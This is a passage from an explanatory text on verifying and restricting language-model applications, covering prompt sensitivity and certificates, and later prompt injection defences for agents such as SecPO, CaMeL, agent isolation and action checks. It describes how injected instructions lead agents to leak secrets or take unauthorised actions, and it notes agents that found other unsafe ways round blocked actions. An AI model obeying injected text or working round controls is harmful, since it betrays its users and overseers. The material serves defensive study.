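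### Correct answers that depend on context

A property has to state which outputs are acceptable. For the heating controller, one line was enough to state that the heater had to stay below 80% power. Writing a property for a chatbot is much harder, because the same message can require different answers on different occasions.

If a customer types "Yes", the right response depends on what the chatbot just asked. The meaning of "The same again, please" depends on the previous order. Casadio and colleagues mention a user who asks whether it is safe to take "these painkillers" with a glass of wine. The answer depends on which painkillers the user means, and perhaps on the user's health and other medicines. The developer can treat the whole conversation as the input, but this makes the input domain much larger and still leaves out facts that the user never mentions.

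The developer's instructions are also part of the context. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026) uses the term *specification fragility* for failures when a task description is ambiguous or leaves something implicit. The requested output format, the order of the conversation and the available tools can all affect what the model does, so a property written for one set-up may not fit another, even with the same model and user message.

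Developers can instead choose a narrower property that a program can check. Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025) point out in *BEAVER* that harmfulness has no complete formal specification, and that no program can decide in every case whether code is secure. They therefore define each property by a fixed test. For example, a response counts as toxic if the classifier Detoxify gives it a score of at least 0.5.

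A proof about a property defined by a test covers the test's result, which may differ from what the developer cares about. For example, "Yes, enjoy your wine" would probably get a low toxicity score even if it were dangerous medical advice.

### Changes in wording and layout

Some changes to a *prompt*, the text given to a language model, should make no difference. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) varied only the layout, for example by writing a label in capitals, replacing a colon with a dash or putting two fields on separate lines. For each of 53 tasks, they measured the *spread*, the difference in accuracy between the best and worst layouts.

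With ten randomly chosen prompt layouts per task, the median spread across the models tested was 7.5 percentage points. On one task, LLaMA-2-13B had a spread of 76 points. GPT-3.5 had a median spread of 6.4 points and a maximum of 56 in a larger search over 320 layouts. Using bigger models, more worked examples in the prompt or models trained to follow instructions did not eliminate the spread. No layout was best for every model, because a layout that suited one often didn't suit another.

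Part of this sensitivity may have come from the scoring. Sclar and colleagues mostly counted a model as correct if it gave the right answer a higher probability than the other permitted answers. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that this method and rigid answer matching exaggerate sensitivity, because a model can give the right answer in an unexpected form. They wrote 12 versions of the instructions for each of six benchmarks and asked a second language model to judge the answers by meaning. On one benchmark, the standard deviation of Gemma-2's accuracy across the 12 versions fell from 28 points under the older scoring to 0.5 under theirs.

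But averages can hide changes in individual answers. Hua and colleagues also had people check the answers to 50 questions from each benchmark. For 27% of the questions, and 48% of those in a set of difficult science questions, the model was right under some versions of the instructions and wrong under others. This inconsistency has little effect on a claim about average accuracy, but it is a serious problem under Burton and Herd's strict criterion, which requires an acceptable output for every permitted input.

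More recent models are still sensitive to typing errors. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, changed one character in each of 10% of the words in four benchmarks. When they replaced a letter with a neighbouring one on the keyboard, GPT-5.4's average accuracy fell from 90.8% to 81.5%. In its reasoning mode, accuracy fell further, from 90.5% to 75.8%. Swapping adjacent letters reduced accuracy by 5 points without reasoning and 9 with it. In the smaller open models they tested, adding filler such as "um" had almost no effect.

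Zhu and colleagues trace the losses to the way typing errors change tokens. An error can split a familiar word into several unusual fragments, which then receive a disproportionate share of the model's attention. In small tests on arithmetic problems, restoring the original attention pattern alone made three of four models worse, because they then attended closely to the wrong fragments. Restoring the original tokens as well recovered 45% to 71% of the loss in three models. Running a spell-checker first did not consistently restore accuracy, so a builder can't assume that standardising the text will solve the problem.

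Some of the changes may have altered the problem itself. Changes to numbers accounted for most of the failures on arithmetic problems, and a typing error that turns 48 into 84 also changes the correct answer. This is the distance problem again, since a rule that permits any single-character error will sometimes permit one that creates a different question.

*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) tested a wider range of changes and checked samples of them for altered meaning. For each type of change, the table gives the largest loss of accuracy that any change caused, averaged over six multiple-choice benchmarks.

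| Type of change | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5 (minimal reasoning) | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered words or spacing, such as typing errors | 6.5 points | 9.3 points | 9.4 points |
| Quotation marks, spaces or blank lines around the prompt | 1.9 points | 0.8 points | 21.6 points |
| Added material, such as a persona or an emotional phrase | 1.6 points | 4.8 points | 14.8 points |
| Paraphrase | 0.4 points | 5.7 points | 0.0 points |

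The commercial models handled extra punctuation much better than the small open model did, but they did not handle typing errors much better. Asking Claude Opus 4.5 to reason step by step reduced its average loss from the most damaging word-level changes only slightly, from 2.8 to 2.4 points. The paraphrase figures may be too favourable, because another language model wrote the paraphrases and may have used wording that such models handle easily. Newer models, which may be less sensitive, had replaced those in both studies by October 2026.

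Romanou and colleagues also calculate how much of the variation in a model's results comes from the questions and how much comes from how someone phrases them. Let Y be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Then

Var(Y) = variance between questions + average variance within a question

where the second term covers different versions of the same question. Suppose a model always gets 80 of 100 questions right, always gets 10 wrong, and gets the other 10 right in half of their versions. Its accuracy is 85%, so the total variance is 0.85 × 0.15 = 0.1275. Each of the ten inconsistent questions has a variance of 0.25, which contributes 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.025 to the average. Phrasing therefore accounts for about 20% of the variance.

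In the researchers' tests, phrasing accounted for more than 25% in the commercial models and about half in most of the open ones. These shares are upper limits, because the researchers ran each version only once and some models can give different answers to identical prompts. As the example shows, a share of 20% can arise even when phrasing affects only a tenth of the questions.

Repeating a prompt won't reveal how sensitive a model is to its wording. *When Stability Fails* (2026) asked models to choose and rank 20 genes from the same data, using two similarly worded prompts. Some models gave nearly the same list each time they received the same prompt, but their lists for the two prompts had few genes in common.

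Even a sentence that seems irrelevant can change a model's behavior. *MemToC* (2026) tested how models respond when a tool's result conflicts with what they learned in training. The prompt included a sentence telling the model that it could not call the tool again. Removing that sentence made Llama 3.1 8B 9.3 points less likely to follow a correct result but had no clear effect on how well it resisted incorrect ones. Rephrasing the question changed the models' resistance to incorrect results by 7 to 15 points, enough to reverse some rankings.

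### Certificates for word substitutions

Around 2019, researchers began to prove properties of small text classifiers for many wordings at once. They gave each word in a sentence a list of permitted replacements and tried to prove that no combination of them would change the classifier's answer. A 20-word sentence with five options for each word, including the original, has 5²⁰, or about 95 trillion, versions. Testing them all at a million per second would take about three years.

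A proof can cover them together by using embeddings. Suppose a classifier represents each word by two numbers:

| Word | First number | Second number |
|---|---|---|
| good | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| great | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| fine | 0.6 | 0.2 |

All three words lie in a box where the first number runs from 0.6 to 0.9 and the second from 0.1 to 0.3. The verifier builds such a box for every position in the sentence and passes the boxes through the network with interval bound propagation. If the resulting bounds allow only one answer, the network gives that answer for all 95 trillion versions of the sentence. The black-box limit doesn't apply here because the verifier has access to the network's weights.

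The boxes also contain points that don't correspond to any word, such as (0.9, 0.1). These points can prevent a proof from succeeding, but any proof that does succeed is still correct.

The certificate covers one original sentence and the listed replacements for its words. It doesn't cover a different word order, an added "not" or a paraphrase with another structure. Someone also has to choose the lists, and whether a replacement is good can depend on the sentence. "Warm" can replace "hot" in a weather report, but not in a sentence about hot sauce.

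### safeNLP and the embedding gap

A paraphrase can change every word and the length of the sentence, so some researchers draw boxes around the embeddings of whole sentences. The safeNLP benchmark, which grew out of work by Casadio and colleagues, represents each sentence by 30 numbers. The networks under test have one hidden layer of 128 neurons and sort sentences into classes, for example by whether a user is asking if the chatbot is human. Each query tests whether a network gives the required label at every point in a box.

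The queries are easy by current standards because the networks have so few inputs and neurons. α,β-CROWN solved all 1,080 in the 2026 competition that Ladner and colleagues report. But the networks are tiny compared with a language model, and the proofs don't cover the separate embedding model that first turns each sentence into numbers.

It is harder to know which sentences a box contains. Every sentence has an embedding, but most lists of 30 numbers are not the embedding of any sentence, and no one can run the embedding model backwards to find the sentences in a box. Casadio and colleagues use the term *embedding gap* for this mismatch between regions of numbers and the meanings they are supposed to represent. It can weaken a guarantee in two ways.

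A verified box may contain few real sentences, or none except the one at its centre. Smaller boxes are easier to verify, but new paraphrases are more likely to fall outside them. Casadio and colleagues measured this trade-off by generating new variations of the original sentences and counting how many landed inside the verified boxes. A benchmark result that reports only the share of boxes verified doesn't show how many new variations those boxes contain.

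Second, a box may contain sentences with the wrong meaning. One of the sentences in their data asks the chatbot whether it is human:

> "i really like too chat to a human. are you one?"

When a language model called Vicuna was asked to rephrase a question about whether the chatbot is human, one result was "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?" This no longer asks whether the chatbot is human. If its embedding falls inside the verified box, a correct proof guarantees that the network will misclassify it, because the box includes a sentence with a different meaning.

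Better-shaped regions reduce both problems. Casadio and colleagues embed a sentence and several variations of it, then fit a box around the embeddings. The convex hull would be tighter, but it is impractical to calculate in so many dimensions. An ordinary box can include a lot of empty space, so they rotate it to fit the points.

Rotating the box helps when, for example, the points lie close to the diagonal from (0, 0) to (1, 1). An ordinary box around them has an area of about 1, while a rotated box 1.4 units long and 0.1 wide has an area of 0.14. The verifier can treat the rotation as an extra linear layer in the network, so it needs no new method.

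These regions were easier to verify than boxes drawn at a fixed distance around each sentence, and they contained more unseen variations. Training the network on difficult points from the same regions improved verification further. But the guarantee applies only to sentences whose embeddings fall inside a verified region, and users can always phrase a question so that its embedding falls outside all of them.

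### Bounds on a language model's outputs

All these proofs concern classifiers, which give one label for each input. A chatbot writes its response one token at a time and usually picks each token at random, according to probabilities the model calculates. The same prompt can therefore produce an acceptable response one time and an unacceptable one the next. Some recent methods fix the prompt and examine the possible responses instead.

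*Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) describes LLMCHECKER, a tool that builds a tree of likely continuations. At each step it keeps the most likely tokens until their combined probability reaches a threshold, such as 90%, or until it has a set number of them. It then calculates the exact probability, within that tree, that the model will produce text of a certain kind, such as biased text.

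Keeping three tokens at each step gives a ten-token continuation 3¹⁰ = 59,049 versions, which is manageable. But if the kept tokens cover 90% of the probability at every step, the tree covers only 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, of the total probability of ten-token responses. A result of zero means only that no biased text occurs in that part. Gross and colleagues also found that replacing a word in the starting text with a synonym could change the results substantially, so a result for one starting text doesn't carry over to a similar one.

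BEAVER, the method from Wadhwa and colleagues, includes the unexplored responses in its bounds:

1. Start with an empty response and bounds of 0 and 1 on the probability that the model's response is acceptable.
2. Take the unresolved response with the highest probability. If it is unfinished, run the model once to find the probability of every possible next token.
3. If it is complete, test whether it is acceptable.
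4. Update the bounds and repeat from step 2, until every unresolved response is very unlikely or the budget runs out.

At any point,

total probability of acceptable responses found ≤ P(acceptable) ≤ 1 − total probability of violations found

Suppose BEAVER has found acceptable responses with a total probability of 0.6 and violations with a total of 0.25. The remaining 0.15 belongs to unresolved responses, so the chance of an acceptable response lies between 0.6 and 0.75. These bounds are correct even if BEAVER stops early.

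Wadhwa and colleagues applied it to five open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters, far more than the networks in the verification competition had. They called a prompt *safe* if the model had at least a 90% chance of responding acceptably, and *risky* if the chance was lower. The table gives the results for two models on 300 prompts per task.

| Model and task | Risky | Safe | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
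| Qwen3-4B, secure code | 103 | 54 | 143 |
| Qwen3-4B, toxicity | 54 | 142 | 104 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, secure code | 155 | 25 | 120 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, toxicity | 279 | 1 | 20 |

BEAVER found up to 7.6 times as many risky prompts as a method that sampled whole responses. It needed fewer runs of the model and took about two minutes per prompt. The prompts were meant to provoke bad responses, so these results don't measure failure rates in ordinary use.

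BEAVER scales to such large models partly because it examines responses of at most 16 or 32 tokens, and longer responses have many more possible continuations. It also needs the model's next-token probabilities, which the developer has but an outside customer often doesn't. The bounds apply when the chatbot picks tokens using the model's original probabilities, so they don't cover a different temperature setting, which makes likely tokens more or less dominant.

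Each set of BEAVER's bounds covers only one exact prompt. If a customer adds a comma, BEAVER has to compute new bounds, and the typing-error results show that small changes can matter. Running BEAVER on every possible 20-token message would be even less feasible than ordinary testing.

Wadhwa and colleagues extend the results to a set of prompts, but only statistically. For each task, they paired ordinary requests with adversarial instructions from a prepared collection, drew 300 combinations at random and ran BEAVER on each one. In the privacy task, a response was a violation if it contained an email address from a list of leaked addresses. With 95% confidence, at least 42% of the combinations in that task were risky for each model. In the secure-code task, the figure was at least 27% for each model and at least 46% for Llama-3.3-70B.

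The same approach could support a safety claim. If BEAVER had certified all 300 combinations as safe, the 3/p rule would give 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of the combinations in the collection were not safe. But a "safe" prompt can still produce a violation up to 10% of the time, so the developer would also need a stricter threshold. The claim would hold only for prompts drawn from that collection in the same proportions, and customers who type free text can write prompts outside it.

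## Restricting text in language-model applications

Developers can make a language-model application more predictable by limiting what people type, how much of their text reaches later steps, or what the application can do after reading it. The table lists six options for an online shop's refund assistant, starting with the one that most restricts what customers can write.

| Restriction | What the customer can send | What remains hard to predict |
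|---|---|---|
| Menu | One of a few buttons | Whether the chosen reason is true |
| Controlled vocabulary | Words from a fixed list | What an odd combination of words means |
| Typed fields | Any text, but only a few extracted values go further | Whether the extracted values are right |
| Separate channels | Any text, marked as data | Whether the model follows instructions in it anyway |
| Topic filter | Any text that the filter accepts | The filter's mistakes, and everything on topic |
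| Limits on actions | Any text | What the assistant writes, and how it uses the actions it still has |

This order is a poor guide to safety. For example, limits on actions don't restrict the customer's text, but they can protect the shop better than a topic filter. Most applications combine several of the six methods.

### A refund assistant

Suppose the shop bases each refund decision on one of six reasons for the return, one of four account states and one of ten bands for the amount. That makes 6 × 4 × 10 = 240 cases. The shop can store the right decision for each case in a table, and an employee who spends a minute on each can check them all in four hours. Because the decision step receives only the band and not the exact amount, these cases cover every possible input. A language model could instead make the decision from a fixed prompt containing the three values, but it might answer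 the same prompt differently on different days.

With a menu, the customer clicks one of the six reasons and the shop needs no language model. Customers whose problem isn't listed have to pick the nearest reason or ask for a person.

A controlled vocabulary gives customers slightly more freedom. Allowing 200 words and at most three per message gives 200 + 200² + 200³ = 8,040,200 possible messages. An ordinary program that processes a million messages per second could process them all in about eight seconds, while a language model that takes a second per message would need about 93 days. Someone would still have to decide what "late damaged" means, and customers would have to learn the permitted words.

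Most shops would rather let customers write normally and have a language model extract the fields. The model should return the reason "faulty" for the message "The kettle leaks and I only bought it last week". A simple program can reject any output that isn't one of the six reasons. The shop should take the account state and the amount from its own records, so that the message determines only the reason. The message can then lead to at most six of the 240 cases for any one order.

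The extraction step remains unverified because its input is free text, and it can return a wrong value that passes the format check. A customer might write "The box was damaged but the kettle is fine, I just don't like the colour", and the model might return "damaged". The decision step then gives the correct answer for the wrong case. If the model gets the reason wrong in 2% of messages and half of those mistakes change the decision, 1% of decisions are wrong even though all 240 cases passed their tests.

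Reliable error rates for this kind of extraction are hard to find. The nearest evidence is a benchmark cited in *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies. Models on this benchmark translated plain language into a formal planning language. Such translations usually follow the rules of the language, but only 24.8% to 34.2% of those on the benchmark had the right meaning. Choosing one of six reasons is much easier, so the shop has to measure its own error rate. If the model makes no mistakes on 300 randomly chosen messages, the 3/p rule gives 95% confidence that it misreads fewer than 1% of such messages.

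The assistant can also show the customer the extracted reason and ask for confirmation. This catches misreadings, but neither confirmation nor a menu detects a customer who lies about the reason.

### Prompt injection

In *prompt injection*, an attacker puts instructions into a model's input to make the model depart from its intended behaviour. The instructions may be in the user's message (direct injection) or in something the model reads during a task, such as an email or a web page (indirect injection). The risk is greatest for *agents*, language-model systems that can use tools, for example to send messages or pay out money.

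Databases had a weakness similar to prompt injection. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) explains that developers solved it by fixing the structure of each database command before adding the user's text. This works because the command language has a grammar that separates commands from data. A language model, however, receives both as one sequence of tokens and may follow instructions anywhere in it.

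Typed fields limit the damage a prompt injection can do. If the refund assistant's model can return only one of six reasons, an injection can at worst make it return the wrong one. For the shop, this is no different from a customer choosing a false reason from a menu, and the shop can limit the loss in the same way, perhaps by having staff approve large refunds.

### Separate channels for instructions and data

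An assistant that summarises documents or answers open questions can't reduce its input to a few fields. Developers can instead mark which text is trusted and train the model to take instructions only from there. StruQ does this by giving untrusted text a message type of its own. SecAlign adds training on pairs of good and bad answers. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *SecPO*, describe how its successor, Meta-SecAlign, builds these pairs:

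1. Take an ordinary instruction together with the data it applies to.
2. Insert an unrelated instruction into the data.
3. Record the original model's answer to the clean version as the preferred answer.
4. Record its answer to the inserted instruction as the rejected answer.
5. Train the model to make the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one.

These methods do well against fixed sets of attacks but much worse against an *adaptive* attacker, who keeps changing the attack in response to the defence. Narisetty and colleagues cite tests in which adaptive attacks on StruQ succeeded almost every time on one benchmark and 80% to 100% of the time on another. The figures for SecAlign were 88% and 46%. Both defended models also became less useful under attack.

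Chen and colleagues trace part of the problem to the training objective. To preserve the model's usefulness, Meta-SecAlign's training keeps it close to the original model's behaviour on the same inputs, including those with injections. But the original model obeys injections. SecPO changes the target to

P_target(answer | text with injection) = P_original(answer | same text without injection)

The right-hand side is available during training because the developers inserted the injections and still have the clean text. SecPO also trains on stronger attacks, which an automated search improves over up to 240 attempts per example.

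The table gives results for Qwen3.6-27B, an open model with 27 billion parameters. AgentDojo and AgentDyn are benchmarks for agents that use tools such as email and banking.

| | Undefended | Meta-SecAlign | SecPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed attacks that succeeded, AgentDojo | 26.9% | 2.2% | 0.0% |
| Cases broken within 800 adaptive attempts, AgentDojo | 81.3% | 78.8% | 8.8% |
| Ordinary tasks completed, AgentDojo | 89.7% | 87.6% | 90.7% |
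| Ordinary tasks completed, AgentDyn | 71.7% | 76.7% | 71.7% |

Meta-SecAlign looks almost as effective as SecPO against fixed attacks but barely better than no defence against adaptive ones. SecPO's improvement seems to come with little loss of usefulness, although its developers ran these tests themselves and the adaptive figure comes from only 80 cases. They warn that stronger attacks may defeat SecPO.

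SecPO assumes that the user is honest and that the system can distinguish trusted text from untrusted text. In the refund assistant, the customer is the most likely attacker, so the developer would have to treat the customer's message as data and trust only the instruction "choose the reason for this return". That is reasonable for extraction but not for a general chatbot, whose users expect it to do what they ask.

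### Topic filters

A topic filter rejects messages unrelated to the application's purpose. It works better with a detailed description of that purpose. In the Microsoft paper *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents*, Copty, Haiby and colleagues (2026) built such descriptions from company policies, job roles and developers' settings. Each description lists the agent's mission, permitted tasks, tools, data and prohibited behaviour. The researchers then sorted 887 test interactions with 35 agents into legitimate use, harmless requests outside the agent's scope, deliberate misuse and attacks.

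The filter's F1 score for out-of-scope requests was 8% when it had only the agent's raw configuration and 76% when it had the structured description. F1 is high only if the filter catches most out-of-scope requests and most of the requests it flags are out of scope. A score of 76% still leaves many mistakes, so the earlier warnings about missed exits and false alarms apply here too.

A filter may also give one verdict for a whole message when only part of it is on topic. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes this problem for a furniture shop's chatbot and suggests a stricter version that compares each message with a list of approved requests and carries out the closest match. An attacker might still trigger the wrong request, but every request on the list should be safe to carry out. However, the chatbot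 will turn away honest customers whose requests the developers didn't anticipate.

No topic filter can stop a false refund claim, because the claim is on topic.

### Limits on actions

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that general-purpose agents built on current language models can offer reliable guarantees. They recommend narrower agents, designed so that untrusted text cannot trigger any harmful action after an agent has read it. They give six designs that apply this principle to different degrees.

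| Design | How it works | Remaining weakness or cost |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never reads their results | It can't handle requests outside the list |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of actions before reading untrusted data | The data can still change the content of an action, such as the text of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model without tools reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | A malicious document can get itself misclassified |
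| Dual LLM | A planning model never reads untrusted text and passes it by name to a second model without tools | The text can still corrupt the second model's output |
| Code, then execute | The planning model writes a program that calls the tools and the second model | As for the dual LLM |
| Context minimisation | The system deletes the user's message before the model writes its reply | The message can still influence which action the model chose |

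The refund assistant is close to an action selector, since the customer's message can only select a reason. It could also use context minimisation, where the model writes its reply from only the extracted reason and the decision. Nothing in the customer's message could then make the model promise a larger refund, but the reply also couldn't mention other details, such as the kettle being a birthday present.

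How much these designs limit a system depends on its task. An email assistant can fix its plan in advance with little loss of usefulness, because other people's emails should rarely determine what it does. An agent that answers questions from a database is more limited, because it can no longer look at one result before deciding what to search for next.

Ordinary security measures also matter. If the refund assistant can open only the logged-in customer's orders, no message can make it refund another customer's order.

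### CaMeL

CaMeL, a 2025 system, implements the last two dual-model designs. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise some meeting notes and send the summary to a colleague.

1. A planning model reads the user's request, but not the notes, and writes a short program that fetches the notes, has them summarised and sends the result to the colleague.
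2. The program fetches the notes and gives them to a second model, which has no tools and writes the summary.
3. Before the program sends anything, CaMeL checks where each piece of data came from and whether its security policy lets the recipient see it.

CaMeL doesn't try to stop instructions hidden in the notes from making the summary misleading, but those instructions can't add another email to the program. Narisetty and colleagues report that CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and used about 2.8 times as many tokens. CaMeL's designers showed that data can still leak indirectly, for example through whether a program stops with an error.

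Peters-Gill and colleagues found that the guarantee can fail when several agents work together, even if each one runs CaMeL. In their example, a coordinating agent collects information about job applicants from a database agent and passes a summary to a messaging agent. The coordinator treats the summary as untrusted data, but the messaging agent receives it as part of its instructions, so its planning model reads text that may contain an injection.

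Giving agents separate channels for instructions and untrusted data corrected this weakness. On the paper's benchmark, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and 0.0% with the separate channels. Using CaMeL on each agent provides no guarantee, and an attacker who knows about the weakness could probably succeed more than 0.2% of the time. The separate channels made the agents less useful, though only modestly for the strongest models.

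### Restricting format or restricting actions

Cheng and Tsao (2026), in *Agent Privilege Separation in OpenClaw*, compared a restriction on format with a restriction on actions. OpenClaw is an open-source platform for agents with many tools. The two researchers built an email assistant on it with the model gpt-5-mini and tried 22,899 attacks from an earlier public competition. Without any added defence, 649 of them (2.83%) succeeded. They then tested three defences on those 649:

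- **Structured messages alone.** A single agent turns each email into a record with fields for the sender, the subject, a summary of the body and any action items. The same agent can send email.
- **Isolation alone.** One agent reads the emails and writes a summary but can't send anything. A second agent can send email but receives only the summary.
- **Both.** The reading agent passes its summary to the sending agent as a structured record.

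The table gives the number of attacks that still succeeded.

| Scenario | Attacks | Structured messages | Isolation | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising 2 emails | 149 | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| Summarising 10 emails | 211 | 30 | 1 | 0 |
| Answering from 10 emails with a search step | 116 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| The same, with budget figures to steal | 173 | 49 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **649** | **92 (14.18%)** | **2 (0.31%)** | **0** |

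The gap between 92 and 2 suggests that removing an action from the agent that reads untrusted text protects much better than restricting the text's format. But the format restriction was loose. The body summary was still free text, and with both defences in place, 63.7% of the injections left traces in the summaries. A check for suspicious phrases recorded these cases without blocking them. If every field had been a choice from a short list, as in the refund assistant, the fields could not have carried an instruction.

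Isolation also restricted what the sending agent could read, so the experiment doesn't measure the effect of removing the tool by itself. The sending agent could still email anyone after reading a summary of untrusted text, which falls short of Beurer-Kellner and colleagues' principle. The two remaining successes happened this way.

The difference between 2 successful attacks and 0 is weak evidence that adding structured messages to isolation helps. If the true success rate with isolation alone were 0.31%, a second run of 649 attacks would produce no successes about 13% of the time.

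The choice of attacks also affects the results. Cheng and Tsao kept only attacks that had worked against the undefended agent. Some may have worked by luck and would have failed on a second try even without a defence, which would make all three defences look better than they are. Cheng and Tsao say they didn't test attacks designed to pass through a summary and a second agent. Under the 3/p rule, zero successes in 649 limits the success rate to about 0.5%, but only for attacks drawn from the same collection. They also give no figures for how well the divided assistant handles ordinary email.

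### Adaptive attackers

Several evaluations in 2026 used attackers that respond to the defence. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an automated attacker that tried more than 20,000 attacks on nine defence set-ups, refining its approach over hundreds of rounds. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The exception was ordinary program code that checked each response before the user received it, which let nothing through in 15,000 attacks. This kind of check is most reliable when the developer knows exactly what to look for, such as a stored password. The refund assistant could use one to block any refund larger than the price paid.

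Narisetty and colleagues tested Progent, which checks each tool call against a set of rules. On three groups of AgentDojo tasks, attacks succeeded 25.8% of the time without Progent and 4.2% with it. An adaptive attack succeeded less often, at 2.6%, which may reflect a weak attack rather than a strong defence. Progent also reduced the share of tasks completed under attack from 45% to 27% and needed about 15 times as many model calls. The test used only eight user tasks per group and a weak model, and the researchers work for a company that sells security tools.

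How well a rule restricts an agent depends on the code that enforces it. In *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component*, Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar (2026) wrote four programs of increasing strictness to check an agent's actions and tried 33 attack variants on each. A list of permitted tools let through 27 variants. Simple checks on the details of each action let through 18, more careful checks let through 6, and permissions tied to the user's task let through 1.

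They then ran the strictest program with two small open models. The models attempted the attacker's action in 64% and 84% of the attacks, and the program let through 1.3% and 7.7%. For the larger model, marking untrusted text and adding a detector instead stopped every attack. But these were fixed attacks, and both measures depend on a model to recognise them. In the researchers' simulations, the attacks that got past the strictest program mostly used permitted actions with false content, such as an untrue report. More checks on the form of an action can't stop these attacks, just as the refund assistant's format check can't detect a false reason.

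Human approval can help with such cases, but it needs a limit on repeated requests. If a reviewer misses 10% of harmful requests, an attacker who can make 20 independent requests has about an 88% chance of getting at least one approved. With a limit of three requests, the chance is 27%. Aljumaily and colleagues also found in simulation that human review alone failed against a persistent attacker.

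A list of permitted tools gives little protection when one tool can do almost anything. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that carry out every step by writing an operating-system command, so the list would contain a single tool that can read files, delete them or send them elsewhere. Attacks succeeded an average of 19.6% of the time across 19 models. Safety classifiers designed for chatbots gave limited protection, and about 44% of attacks still succeeded on a harder subset. Stronger warnings in the prompt worked better, cutting the success rate from 58.2% to 14.3%, but they made some models less useful.

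### A formal definition of security

Testing can't rule out every attack, so some researchers have tried to prove that none will work. They first need a definition of security that a useful agent can meet. If security meant that nothing outsiders receive could depend on private data, a calendar assistant couldn't tell them when its owner is free.

*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) compares an agent with an imaginary reference agent that follows the same plan under the same controls but never obeys untrusted text. The real agent is *relatively secure* if an attacker can learn nothing from it that the reference agent wouldn't reveal. For example, if the owner has told the agent to send her calendar to anyone who asks for a meeting, an injection that obtains the calendar reveals nothing extra. If an injection can also obtain her password-reset code, which the reference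 agent wouldn't reveal, the agent is not relatively secure.

Dongol proves that an agent is relatively secure if, when it first reads untrusted text, the system permanently withdraws every tool that an injection could use. The proof holds for any plan and doesn't depend on how well the model resists injections. It assumes that a trusted program carries out the plan, that each injection causes a single tool call, and that the moments when the model obeys an injection are fixed in advance. It doesn't cover what an attacker could learn from the timing of messages.

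An agent that has read an email should lose the ability to send messages before it reads a secret. Otherwise, an injection in the email can make the agent send the secret.

The refund assistant can't follow this rule completely, because it has to pay refunds after reading the customer's message. The theorem also covers only leaks of information, not injections that obtain an undeserved refund without revealing any data. The 240-case table and the small number of reasons a message can select protect the shop against such injections.

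A system that blocks every action is relatively secure but useless, so Dongol notes that developers must check separately whether the agent still completes its tasks. Dantas and colleagues describe a study of agents handling customer transactions, in which the controls blocked 94% of unsafe actions. In most settings, the agents still completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe ways to proceed. Though this is a single study, it gives the shop good reason to count how many honest customers receive the right refund as well as how many attacks fail.
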